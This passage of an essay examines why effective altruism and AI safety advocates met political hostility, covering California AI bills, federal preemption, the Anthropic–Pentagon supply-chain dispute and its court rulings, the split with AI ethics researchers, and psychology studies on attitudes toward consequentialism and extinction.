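Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House science committee, made a milder argument that AI ethics researchers also make. She complained that the bill was skewed towards hypothetical existential risks and neglected misinformation and discrimination. This argument may have had some influence. Less than two weeks before the veto, Newsom asked an audience which of AI's risks were demonstrable and which were hypothetical, which suggests he had heard the argument, though he could have thought of it himself. Lofgren represents part of Silicon Valley, so she had reason to listen to technology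 companies regardless of what ethics researchers said.

A year later Newsom signed SB 53, another of Wiener's bills. The law requires large developers to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks and to report serious safety incidents, and it protects whistleblowers. It has no equivalent of SB 1047's audits or shutdown rule. After the bill passed, OpenAI said it could "live with it", according to The Decoder. Anthropic had supported the bill, and Jack Clark compared its requirements to the labels on food and medicine. He would have preferred a federal standard but thought Congress was too slow.

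Groups with ties to effective altruism backed both bills, so those ties can't explain why one failed and the other passed. The simplest explanation is that SB 53 required much less of companies. But AI had also improved, and Newsom had received a report from experts he appointed after the veto, including Li. David Sacks's accusation that Anthropic was fear-mongering couldn't have affected the signing, which happened two weeks earlier.

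### Federal attempts to override the states

Sacks had more chance to influence the fight over preemption, the use of federal law to override state law. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove that provision. Supporters then failed to attach a similar measure to a defence bill. In December Donald Trump instead signed an executive order, directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and threatening some states with the loss of federal broadband money.

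Sacks, an opponent of effective altruism, helped to shape the order. He had spent the two months before it attacking Anthropic and the "Doomer Industrial Complex". But the House had passed its ten-year ban five months before he attacked Anthropic, and technology companies had an obvious interest in avoiding 50 sets of rules. The order's example of a bad state law was Colorado's ban on algorithmic discrimination, a central concern of AI ethics, so people who dislike AI regulation don't seem to distinguish carefully between AI ethics and AI safety.

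The Senate vote also shows that the states' defenders depended little on effective altruists. Those defenders included Republican governors, attorneys general from both parties, child-safety campaigners and musicians who feared that AI would copy their voices. AI safety groups also opposed the ban, but pleasing them was surely not why 99 senators voted against it.

In June 2026 Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, offered a compromise in a 269-page draft bill. It would freeze state laws on AI development for three years and require twice-yearly audits of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). Labour unions, consumer advocates and House Democrats objected within days. So did an AI safety group, which thought the draft did too little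 about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

The draft is some evidence that the backlash had not shut safety proposals out of Congress. Seven months after Sacks denounced the doomers, a Republican proposed compulsory audits, which went further than SB 53. However, he did so before the administration's much louder attacks in September.

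Federal preemption of state AI laws was still in dispute at the end of November. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports that the privacy group EPIC had contested every federal attempt at preemption since December 2025. EPIC argues that neither a president nor an agency can erase a state law. That argument is about who has the power to make law, and someone can accept it without having any view on whether AI could cause human extinction.

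### Anthropic and the Pentagon

The Pentagon case is different because an official used the words "effective altruism" when announcing the decision. Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) gives the fullest account of the dispute.

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Anthropic's model, Claude, in 2024. The company received a top-secret clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it received an agreement worth up to $200 million. Its military contract terms prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and "lethal autonomous warfare". That autumn the Defense Department, which now calls itself the Department of War, told Anthropic to drop its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept the bans on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal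 autonomous warfare.

Dario Amodei's reasons were mostly practical. He argued that Claude wasn't reliable enough to choose whom to kill, and that surveillance law predated what AI could do with Americans' data. He also offered several times to help the department move to another supplier.

On 24 February 2026 Pete Hegseth met Amodei and praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities". He said the department would designate Anthropic a supply chain risk unless it accepted the new terms by 5 p.m. on 27 February. As an alternative, he threatened to declare the company essential to national security and force it to supply Claude without limits. It was odd to suggest that the same company could be both a supply chain risk and essential to national security.

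Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next afternoon Trump called Anthropic a "RADICAL LEFT, WOKE COMPANY" and ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology. About an hour later Hegseth accused the company of hiding behind the rhetoric of effective altruism, mocked its "defective altruism", and banned military contractors from doing any business with it. That evening Anthropic's *Statement on the comments from Secretary of War Pete Hegseth* (2026) said the company supported all lawful national-security uses except the two in dispute.

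Emil Michael wrote the department's four-page memo justifying the decision three days after Hegseth announced it. He feared that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude during a military operation. The department later backed away from this concern, because Anthropic can't access a model once the military has installed it, and argued instead that the company might secretly build its "moral and policy judgments" into a future version.

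The best reason to think Anthropic's ideology mattered is that a general may reasonably wonder what a supplier that believes humanity's future is at stake would do to stop a war it disapproved of. Justice Department lawyers added that AI models are too large and opaque to inspect like ordinary hardware, according to Fortune's *Judge* (2026). Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres had similarly argued that nobody can properly test a general-purpose system.

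But the department conceded that Claude was no riskier in this respect than any other company's model. Anthropic's convictions were already known during the 18 months of vetting, when the department raised no such concern. On 4 March, two days after describing Anthropic as hostile, Michael emailed Amodei that they were "very close" to a deal.

### Two courts, two rulings

Anthropic had to sue in two places because the department had relied on two different laws, as Anthropic (2026) explained in a brief to the appeals court in Washington.

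| | San Francisco, 27 August | Washington, D.C., 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| Who decided | One district judge | Three appeals judges, 2–1 |
| What Anthropic challenged | Trump's order, Hegseth's ban on contractors, and a designation under one procurement law | A separate designation under a 2018 procurement law |
| Who won | Anthropic, on nearly all its claims | The department |
| Main reason | Officials had punished the company for criticising them | The department had enough support for finding a security risk |

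Judge Lin had to decide whether the government would have acted anyway, which is almost the same question that anyone assessing the backlash faces. Under the law on retaliation, Anthropic first had to show that its public statements were a substantial reason for the punishment. The government then had to prove that it would have done the same if the company had refused the terms quietly. Lin ruled that it hadn't. The private negotiations had been polite throughout, and officials didn't mention a supply chain risk until after the dispute reached the newspapers.

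Hegseth's insult about effective altruism hurt his own case, because Lin quoted it as evidence of his motive. But she found that the government punished Anthropic for criticising it in public, which is different from punishing the company for its links to a philosophical movement.

In April, the appeals court in Washington refused to suspend the second designation. According to MeriTalk, the panel reasoned that one company's "relatively contained" financial loss mattered less than judges interfering with military supplies during a war. In September, the majority held that the department had "ample support" for treating Claude as a security risk, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). The same reasoning would apply equally to a supplier with no connection to effective altruism. Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply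 chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic was considering a further appeal.

Together, the rulings let the Pentagon keep Claude out of its own systems and out of contractors' work for it, but not forbid those contractors to use Claude for other customers. They also block Trump's order from binding the rest of the government. Anthropic had estimated that the full set of measures would cost it billions of dollars in 2026 revenue. Meanwhile, the government kept seeking Anthropic's help. In April, White House officials discussed working with the company on its new model, Mythos, which the National Security Agency had reportedly begun to use.

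I doubt that effective altruism made much difference to the outcome. Trump gave his order first and blamed left-wing politics. OpenAI announced a deal with the Pentagon within hours, although it too had taken Open Philanthropy's money and its leaders had also warned about extinction. The difference between the companies that day was that Anthropic had publicly refused the terms. The comparison isn't perfect, because their relations with the administration differed in other ways.

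The movement's ideas may also have helped to cause the dispute, separately from the backlash against them. Effective altruists had helped to form the circle Anthropic's founders came from, and the company told the court that giving up the two limits would "erode the very purpose for which our company was founded". The link is loose, since plenty of people oppose killer robots and mass surveillance without having heard of longtermism. Chris Coons, a Democratic senator, called the two limits "commonsense policies" in his office's *Ranking Member Coons statement on Pentagon–Anthropic dispute* (2026).

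### Investigations of the charities

A government that wanted to hurt AI safety organisations could investigate the charities that fund them. Journalists carried out the known investigations of effective altruist charities in 2026. In the Washington Examiner article *Anthropic allies are behind 'independent' groups ringing AI alarm bells*, Crozier (2026) traced money from Anthropic's allies to groups that warn about AI. In *INVESTIGATION*, published in the Stanford Review in October, Wang (2026) alleged a "premeditated" effort by effective altruists to win public support for a slowdown through political committees, philanthropies and research groups.

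These articles may well encourage an official inquiry, but they are not official inquiries themselves. An agency can also investigate for months without announcing it, and the charities may prefer not to disclose it.

Congress had come closer to investigating a charity in December 2023, when leaders of the House science committee from both parties questioned the federal standards agency about its plans to fund outside research on AI safety. They complained in a letter that work in the field was often self-referential and had not faced enough expert criticism.

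In 2025, while fighting a lawsuit by Elon Musk, OpenAI served subpoenas on several non-profits that had criticised it, including Encode, a sponsor of both California bills. OpenAI said it wanted to know whether Musk was behind the groups. Whatever the motive, a small organisation must spend time and legal fees answering a subpoena, and organisations that fear receiving one may criticise less.

### The pause letter and the break with AI ethics

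AI safety researchers also need allies, and AI ethics researchers, who had criticised the same companies for years, were natural ones. But the two groups quarrelled openly in March 2023 over a letter from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with catastrophic risks. The letter called for laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. Musk, Yoshua Bengio and eventually more than 30,000 others signed it. It warned about propaganda and lost jobs as well as the loss of control over civilisation.

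The letter's first footnote cited "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", a 2021 paper by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell, to support a warning about AI with "human-competitive intelligence". The paper had argued that a language model strings together likely sequences of words without understanding them, and that such models can reproduce the prejudices in their training data. It hadn't claimed that language models had human-competitive intelligence, and the four researchers were annoyed by the citation.

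Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell replied within days to the Future of Life Institute's March 2023 open letter, which called for a pause on training AI systems more powerful than GPT-4. They liked some of the letter's proposals, such as watermarks to identify synthetic media, but thought that "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed these proposals. They called longtermism a dangerous ideology. They were worried about companies that exploit workers, take people's data and concentrate power, and they wanted laws against those practices now.

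This is the one outcome here where longtermism's reputation clearly reached the people deciding, because the critics were choosing whether to join an alliance and named the ideology as a reason to refuse. That reason still may not have been decisive. They also thought the letter exaggerated what language models could do, and would presumably have objected to that without longtermism. Gebru and Mitchell had also left Google after a bitter dispute that began with the paper, so they had reason to resent its use in support of someone else's campaign.

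Each side thinks the other has made regulation harder. AI ethics researchers argue that talk of powerful digital minds advertises the companies' products and gives politicians an excuse to put off rules on discrimination or labour. Safety advocates reply that dismissing catastrophe as science fiction helps companies that want no rules at all. They can cite Lofgren, who used present harms to argue against SB 1047. AI ethics researchers lack an equally clear example of a law on present harms that failed because legislators worried about extinction.

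Still, one congresswoman's letter is weak evidence that the split caused the veto. It seems more likely that the split made it harder for AI safety researchers to learn from AI ethics researchers, who generally knew much more about auditing real systems and working with unions and civil rights groups.

### Alliances with people who disagree

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute tried again with a much shorter statement, which called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and strong public support for it. The signatories included Bengio, Prince Harry, Trump's former chief strategist Steve Bannon and Barack Obama's former national security adviser Susan Rice.

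The statement could attract both Bannon and Rice because it left out the reasons for a ban. They could sign it without caring about the distant future or agreeing with each other. But because the statement was so brief, it is unclear whether they would support the same law. A ban needs someone to define superintelligence, inspect data centres and punish offenders, possibly in other countries, and a nationalist and a former diplomat may have very different ideas about how to do this.

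Another mixed group supported Anthropic in its fight with the Pentagon. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, which defends civil liberties online, and the libertarian Cato Institute joined the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression's *Brief of Amici Curiae in Support of Plaintiff’s Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026). Calvert (2026), of the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, criticised officials for making flimsy allegations against businesses in *Anthropic’s Win Exposes the Dangers of Hollow National Security Claims*. These allies supported free speech more than AI safety, and they may well oppose Anthropic the next time it supports a regulation.

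A November 2026 statement organised by the Center for AI Safety said that Anthropic, a company often linked with effective altruism, is "not a safe AI company". According to The Next Web, the statement accused Anthropic of warning about self-improving AI while racing to build it first, and its signatories ranged from safety researchers to accelerationists. The computer scientist Judea Pearl and the psychologist Steven Pinker signed it. The center counted more than 1,000 signatures within a week.

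The signatories may want different things. An accelerationist may sign because Anthropic favours regulation, while a safety researcher may sign because Anthropic doesn't favour enough of it. Hendrycks advises xAI, one of Anthropic's competitors. I expect this coalition would split as soon as someone proposed a law.

### Lost influence or free publicity?

Many safety advocates think that their association with effective altruism reduces their influence. An official who has read that the movement is a cult of billionaires may skip a meeting or ignore a report, and nobody outside the office will know why. Nolan and Forlini describe a related fear that the attacks could destroy the common ground on AI rules that was quietly forming between the parties. A Republican who might have supported audits in June 2026 had more to lose by doing so after September, once the president had called the danger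 a hoax.

The opposite view is that the officials helped AI safety. They gave the warnings more publicity, and most Americans were already worried. Fights with the government also brought Anthropic new defenders. But publicity about AI risk doesn't necessarily lead to laws, and someone who learns about the risk from an attack on effective altruism may remember only the claim that the people who worry about it are strange.

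The publicity and the stigma could both be real, because they affect different people. The publicity reaches voters, while the stigma matters most to officials and conservative politicians, who make decisions sooner. The money and power at stake would probably have produced much the same results on SB 1047, preemption and the Pentagon contract without any backlash. The backlash may have done more harm by preventing bills from being introduced and meetings from taking place. Lobbyists' diaries would help to measure that harm, as would counting how many of the Republicans who favoured audits in June still favour them when Congress next votes on AI.

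Attacks on effective altruism have given politicians who want strict AI rules a reason to criticise effective altruists first, to show that they aren't among them. That may be good for AI safety, but the effective altruists who funded much of the early work will find that some of their most useful allies strongly dislike them.

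## Whether the values themselves provoked the hostility

People who attack effective altruism usually give several reasons at once, and the one they stress may not be the one that moved them. In its memo, the White House complained about shrimp while it was trying to prevent AI regulation. To find the cause, it helps to work out what we would expect to see under each possible explanation, then compare that with who attacked, when they started, what they said and whom else they attacked.

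The hostility has five main possible causes. Critics may dislike the longtermist vision of a good future, with its digital minds and settled galaxies, or the maximising style of reasoning, which compares everyone's needs by calculation. They may be reacting to misconduct, above all the fraud at FTX, or to the power of a few donors and the people they fund. Or the movement may threaten their profits or political plans. Only the vision of the future is strictly a matter of values, although counting all beings equally also involves a judgement about whose lives matter.

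| Possible cause | When hostility should rise | Who should attack | What they should complain about | Whom else they should attack | Does the record fit? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vision | When people learn of it | People with another ideal of human life | Posthumans, digital minds, space settlement | Accelerationists with similar dreams | Yes for Torres and Hendrycks, poorly for officials |
| Maximising reasoning | From the start | Philosophers, defenders of family and nation | Cold calculation, neglect of justice and loyalty | Effective altruists who work on malaria | Yes for philosophers, but few people are angry about bednets |
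| Misconduct | After November 2022 | Members, donors, journalists | Fraud and ignored warnings | Other dishonest organisations | Explains the losses after FTX, not the earlier criticism |
| Concentrated power | As money and influence grow | Outsiders, the left | Unelected donors and advisers | Other rich donors and technology companies | Yes, especially since 2021 |
| Threatened interests | When regulation comes closer | Investors, companies, officials | Fear-mongering, helping China | Anyone who wants to restrain AI | Best fit for investors and officials |

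Hostility can have several causes at once, and it is easy to find a self-interested motive for almost any critic. In a September 2026 article, Torres asked readers for 97 more paid subscriptions to cover the year's bills, but that is not enough to conclude that Torres opposes longtermism for the money. Self-interest is a good explanation only if the timing and targets of the criticism also fit it.

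### Before and after FTX

Misconduct at FTX can't have started the hostility, because Amia Srinivasan, Alice Crary, Torres, and Cremer and Kemp all published their criticisms before the exchange collapsed. Torres recalls a colleague at the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk saying in 2019 that "Effective Altruism is the devil". Torres strongly disagreed at the time but mostly agreed within a few months, almost three years before the bankruptcy.

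FTX did change what critics mention first. Restating the case against the movement in 2026, Torres said "the most obvious thing to mention" was that it had produced Sam Bankman-Fried.

Academic philosophers changed their arguments much less. Persson and Savulescu (2024), in *On the prospects of longtermism*, disputed William MacAskill's optimism about improving the far future, and their objections don't depend on anything Bankman-Fried did at FTX. They accepted that people rarely harm others for its own sake, but argued that harming is easier than benefiting, so the side effects of what people do for themselves and their families will tend to be bad for others. They also doubted that longtermist values could last while people remain so partial to those close to them.

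The vision also can't by itself explain why hostility rose so sharply after 2020, because it had stayed the same. Nick Bostrom described a universe full of digital minds in 2003, and for well over a decade hardly anyone outside philosophy was angry about it. Meanwhile, the movement's money and influence grew. Rao, who has known rationalists for nearly 20 years, used to ignore them and now finds them "too big and consequential to safely ignore".

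Defenders of the vision explanation can reply that people don't take offence at ideas they haven't heard of, so power may have provoked hostility partly by making the vision better known. Power also gave people more reason to care about the vision, since most will tolerate ambitious plans for humanity's future until the people who hold them start advising the government.

### The malaria work and the AI work

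Effective altruists chose both malaria and AI as causes by calculation. If calculation were enough to provoke hostility, their work on malaria should have provoked a lot of it. Philosophers have objected to how the movement compares charities, and the White House complained in its memo that the movement puts foreigners over citizens. But the officials' campaign in September 2026 followed a week of warnings about AI and had nothing to do with malaria.

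Some critics seem not to know about the malaria work. *Effective Altruism, AI, and Heresy* (Johnson, 2026), a left-wing newsletter article, describes effective altruists as wanting to spend money on asteroids and rogue AI instead of saving poor people of colour. Olvera instead credits the movement with bednets, seasonal malaria medicine, vitamin A, payments to families who vaccinate their babies, and early funding for the campaign to build more American housing. Johnson is wrong about where much of the money goes. The mistake suggests that AI now shapes the movement's reputation even among people who would presumably approve of the rest of its work.

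The AI work concerns the far future, gives the movement influence in Washington and threatens investors, while the malaria work does none of these things. The comparison suggests that maximising reasoning was not the only cause of the hostility, but it can't show which of these three differences matters most.

### Safety advocates outside the movement

In November 2025 Pope Leo XIV called on people who build AI "to cultivate moral discernment as a fundamental part of their work", according to the Tech Oversight Project's *Big Tech Thinks It’s Bigger Than God* (2025). Marc Andreessen answered with a mocking meme, then deleted it after a public backlash, as Gizmodo's *Marc Andreessen Deletes Post Criticizing the Pope After Backlash* (2025) reports. People don't regard the Pope as an effective altruist. Andreessen was also already hostile to AI ethics, a field in which many researchers despise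 longtermism.

OpenAI's subpoenas to its critics are a similar case. At least seven non-profits received them, according to NBC News' *OpenAI accused of using legal tactics to silence nonprofits* (2025). One was Encode, which had three full-time employees. Encode's general counsel, Nathan Calvin, accused OpenAI in Fortune's *A 3-person policy non-profit that worked on California's AI safety law* (2025) of using intimidation to undermine California's SB 53 while legislators were still debating it. OpenAI suspected the groups of working for Elon Musk, not of being too concerned with the distant future.

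Threatened interests explain these cases much better than any objection to longtermist values does. But the values may still determine how much an attack hurts the attacker. Andreessen had to retreat when he mocked the Pope, whereas officials faced no obvious consequences for mocking effective altruists. Nolan and Forlini call the movement a textbook political target for Donald Trump, because most of its members lean left and some have advocated open borders. An official who wants to discredit AI regulation has good reason to attack its least popular supporters.

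### Accelerationists with grand visions

Andreessen wants humanity to settle other planets too, yet the administration hired people from his circle and adopted some of his arguments. If officials were hostile to grand technological visions in general, they should have been hostile to his. The obvious difference between him and the longtermists is that he doesn't want to regulate AI.

Some other critics do pass this test. Torres and Timnit Gebru attack accelerationists and longtermists alike, as we would expect if the vision offends them. Greenwood wants AI to get the slow, boring kind of regulation that drones got, and Williams wants to stop the AI companies. Neither has an obvious commercial reason to dislike effective altruists, so interests can't explain all of the hostility.

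One weakness of the comparison is that accelerationists may share the longtermists' hopes for space without sharing their belief that a foreigner, or someone born in a thousand years, counts as much as a neighbour. Sankar (2026), an executive at the defence software company Palantir, objected to that belief in *The Dangerous Ideology Behind the AI Warnings* on the day Trump called AI risk a hoax. He thought it strange that effective altruists question whether people should put their own country, species and children first. Officials who agree with him may sincerely dislike the movement's values without objecting to its hopes for space.

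### Utopian and doom-laden at once

Torres accuses longtermists of chasing a utopia, while Sankar calls their outlook "a recipe for despair and decline" and Emil Michael calls it dystopian. These critics seem at first to be reacting to different things.

When a longtermist says that AI might bring a wonderful future or kill everyone, one critic can attack the utopia and another the catastrophe. Johnson makes both charges together, describing rationalists as a movement awaiting a "Machine God" that some of them welcome and others dread. The belief that AI will soon transform everything could therefore have caused both complaints.

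The contradiction counts against the narrower claim that the picture of paradise provoked everyone. Michael and Andreessen complain about warnings, which an advocate would still have to give without ever mentioning paradise. Sankar's essay is a mixed case, with charges about values, power and interests. Besides complaining about loyalty, he compares effective altruists to Lenin's vanguard, a small group that claims special insight into the future and a right to make others comply, and he says they want to restrict Americans' access to AI. Counting how often each kind of charge appears wouldn't tell us which one made him write the essay.

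### Trust in people who calculate

Psychologists have tested whether people dislike the kinds of judgement that effective altruists make. *The costs of being consequentialist* (Everett, Faber and colleagues, 2018) reports four studies with 2,086 participants in total. The studies separated two judgements that a consequentialist may endorse: harming one person to save several, and helping strangers before family because more people benefit.

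One of their stories is about a grandmother who wins $2,000 and can either pay for her grandson's car repairs or give the money to the Against Malaria Foundation, which supplies bednets. In the first study, which had 192 participants, 81% of those who read this story thought she should help her grandson. Across this story and a similar one about volunteering, participants rated a woman who helped strangers as less loyal than one who helped family (4.6 against 6.6 on a seven-point scale) and a worse friend (5.1 against 6.1). But they thought her just as moral, and a better political leader (5.1 against 4.5).

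Participants judged harm much more severely. In the second study, 953 people learned how a partner had answered a dilemma, such as whether to push a man off a footbridge to stop a runaway trolley from killing five others. They rated the morality of partners who would sacrifice someone at 4.4 and that of partners who wouldn't at 5.6. When they could entrust up to 30 cents to the partner, they gave 17 cents to those who would sacrifice someone and 20 cents to those who wouldn't. In the dilemmas about helping, they gave about 18.5 cents whichever answer the partner had chosen.

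This fits the mild reaction to bednets. It also suggests why longtermism might frighten people who believe, as Torres does, that its followers could sacrifice the living for the unborn. A longtermist who would accept a massacre so that humanity could settle the galaxies resembles the man-pusher, while one who only asks for donations resembles the grandmother. The FTX fraud made it easier to believe that longtermists were like the man-pusher, although people would have hated an ordinary fraud too.

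There is some evidence that the grandmother's choice also bothers people morally. Across the four studies in *Biased Benevolence*, participants found it less acceptable to help distant strangers when this meant not helping someone closer with the same resources.

But people don't always distrust consequentialists. In *Deontologists are not always trusted over utilitarians* (2023), Bostyn, Chandrashekar and Roets analysed trust games played by 930 Americans and Canadians. The players considered a gas leak in a military hospital, where a doctor could save several patients by venting the gas onto one soldier. They trusted partners who agreed with them and distrusted those who didn't. Most favoured saving the patients, so on average they trusted the utilitarians more. If this holds generally, effective altruists attract distrust because few people share their moral views, and people with any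 other unusual morality would attract it too.

### How bad is extinction?

*The Psychology of Existential Risk* (Schubert, Caviola and Faber, 2019) tested the value judgement at the centre of longtermism. It adapted a question from the philosopher Derek Parfit about three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80% of people, and one that kills everyone. Most people rank them in that order, from best to worst. The question is whether the difference is greater between the first and second outcomes or between the second and third. Someone who counts deaths will choose the former, while someone who cares most about humanity's future will choose the latter, because humanity can't recover from extinction.

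The table gives the share who chose the second difference, and so found extinction uniquely bad, among people who ranked the outcomes as expected.

| Group | No prompt | Asked to consider the long term | Told that survivors' descendants would have a very good future |
|---|---|---|---|
| British public | 23% | 50% | 77% |
| American public | 19% | 39% | 67% |
| Oxford students | 37% | – | 77% |
| People who consider existential risk the most important cause | 86% | – | 95% |

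The very good future had no wars, crime or depression. Describing it led most people to give the longtermists' answer, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that hopeful visions repel the public. But that version's description of extinction also mentioned the permanent loss of human knowledge and culture, so the good future may not explain the whole change. The future was also easy to like, because it had humans in it and participants heard nothing about a billionaire wanting to build it or what they would have to give up for it.

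The last row shows a real difference in values between the movement and the public, though it covers only 65 people, recruited through the Effective Altruism Newsletter and social media groups.

*Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction* (Coleman, Caviola and colleagues, 2026) found that 63% of one American sample agreed that preventing extinction should be society's very highest priority. But when a second sample ranked eight issues, extinction came sixth, behind healthcare, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order. The median American put the chance of extinction this century at 5% and thought it would have to reach 30% to become the top priority. In China the figures were 15% and 40%.

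Coleman and colleagues also gave some participants a 10- to 15-minute lesson in expected value. The lesson didn't make them give extinction a higher priority, but their median estimate of its probability fell from 12% to 5%.

Most people reject the strong longtermist's ranking even after someone explains the arithmetic, but this disagreement is far from hostility. The median American in the study wanted the world to spend 11% of its income on preventing extinction, which is about the level at which Hilary Greaves and MacAskill were no longer sure that strong longtermism would hold.

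### Concern for people who don't exist yet

Only a minority of people share the longtermists' impartiality about time. Syropoulos, Law and colleagues (2025) ran eight studies with 6,866 participants and found that roughly 20% had high and equal concern for future generations, however distant. In four experiments with 4,698 participants, *Intertemporal empathy decline* found that people felt less empathy for someone suffering in the future than for someone suffering now, even when they expected the pain to be the same. Across 15 studies, *Future Generations Hold the Lowest Moral Standing* found that people had less moral concern for future generations than for present-day groups they already care little about.

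People who cared little about future generations would ignore longtermists. They would probably get angry only if longtermists seemed to be taking something away from them. In three studies with over 8,700 participants in total (Syropoulos, 2025), Law, Young and Syropoulos (2025) found that appeals on behalf of future generations made people care more about those generations. But when participants had a fixed amount of concern to distribute, they took some of the increase from members of their own group.

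This result gives some support to the memo's complaint about putting hypothetical people over the living. Even if sympathy is unlimited, a government has a limited budget to divide between the two groups. The memo's readers may therefore have recognised a real trade-off, even though its anonymous author had other reasons for pointing it out.

### From experiments to politics

None of these studies measured hostility to effective altruism. The participants were mostly online volunteers paid a dollar or two to judge a fictional grandmother or catastrophe. The people who publicly attacked the movement were professors, investors and officials, who had far more at stake and much stronger opinions. The experiments can help explain why some audiences sympathized with the attacks, but they provide very little evidence about the critics' motives.

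A better experiment would describe a fictional movement and randomly vary five things: whether its ideal future belongs to humans or digital minds, whether it ranks causes by calculation, whether a donor committed fraud, whether its money comes from one couple or thousands of people, and whether it wants strict AI laws. Participants would say how strongly they would oppose it. Congressional staff and technology investors would be more useful participants than the general public, but much harder to recruit.

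### Different causes for different critics

The movement's values are the main cause of hostility among philosophers. Srinivasan, Crary, and Persson and Savulescu criticised its reasoning or its hopes for the far future, and their objections would remain even if Bankman-Fried had been honest. Many philosophical critics aren't hostile in any strong sense, since philosophers publish objections to theories they admire.

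AI ethics researchers have mixed reasons for their hostility. The longtermist vision of the future clearly matters to Torres and Gebru, who attack accelerationists for it too. But when Gebru and her co-authors rejected the 2023 pause letter, they also complained about exploited workers, stolen data and concentrated power. If longtermists gave up on digital minds but kept the same donors and friends at Anthropic, some of these critics would be a little less hostile, but few would become allies. The same is probably true of left-wing journalists, who write more about billionaires than about the far future.

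Threatened interests best explain the investors' attacks, because the attacks extend beyond effective altruism to the Pope and AI ethics. The investors may still be sincere. Andreessen argues that slowing AI down will cause deaths, which is a moral claim about people alive today, and he may well believe it. Since that belief also favors his investments, nothing he has said so far shows which of the two motivates him.

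Officials had a contract dispute with Anthropic, a stock market to protect and a race with China to win, and they attacked within days of the warnings. These threatened interests explain the timing and targets of their attacks, and the movement's values explain much of what they said. Some conservatives would sincerely dislike a philosophy that gives strangers the same weight as family even if nobody had invented AI, but they would probably have said little about it.

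The movement's vision of the future matters most to critics who also fear AI. Dan Hendrycks and Williams object that effective altruists are too willing to let AI inherit the future. A clear commitment to keeping humans in charge might satisfy them, but better conduct or more donors wouldn't.

### Promoting flourishing or arguing from survival

AI safety organisations can make their case without any vision of flourishing, because the risk to people alive today is reason enough. This also makes it easier to work with people who disagree about everything else. But arguing only about survival wouldn't have protected them from Andreessen or the administration, who were attacking the warnings about survival themselves.

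Longtermists cannot hide the vision of a universe of digital minds by keeping quiet about it. Bostrom's papers are public, and Hendrycks built much of his case from such texts. A group that campaigns on survival while privately hoping for that future will look dishonest when someone quotes those texts.

Advocates of the flourishing agenda should expect most of the extra hostility to come from philosophers, AI ethics researchers and people who fear human replacement. How much they get will depend on which future they describe. Schubert and colleagues' study described a future without wars, crime or depression, and people found it persuasive. MacAskill's *Better Futures* essays argue that a peaceful, happy world could still lose most of the value a future might have. People who accept this would have to be disappointed by a world they would love to live in, and nobody has tested how the public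 reacts to the argument.

The safest version to promote is probably the one MacAskill prefers, in which no single group takes power and people keep the ability to change course. To reassure critics like Hendrycks, its advocates would also have to say whether humans could ever choose to hand over control permanently. Many longtermists would rather leave that question open, but people will probably keep asking it.
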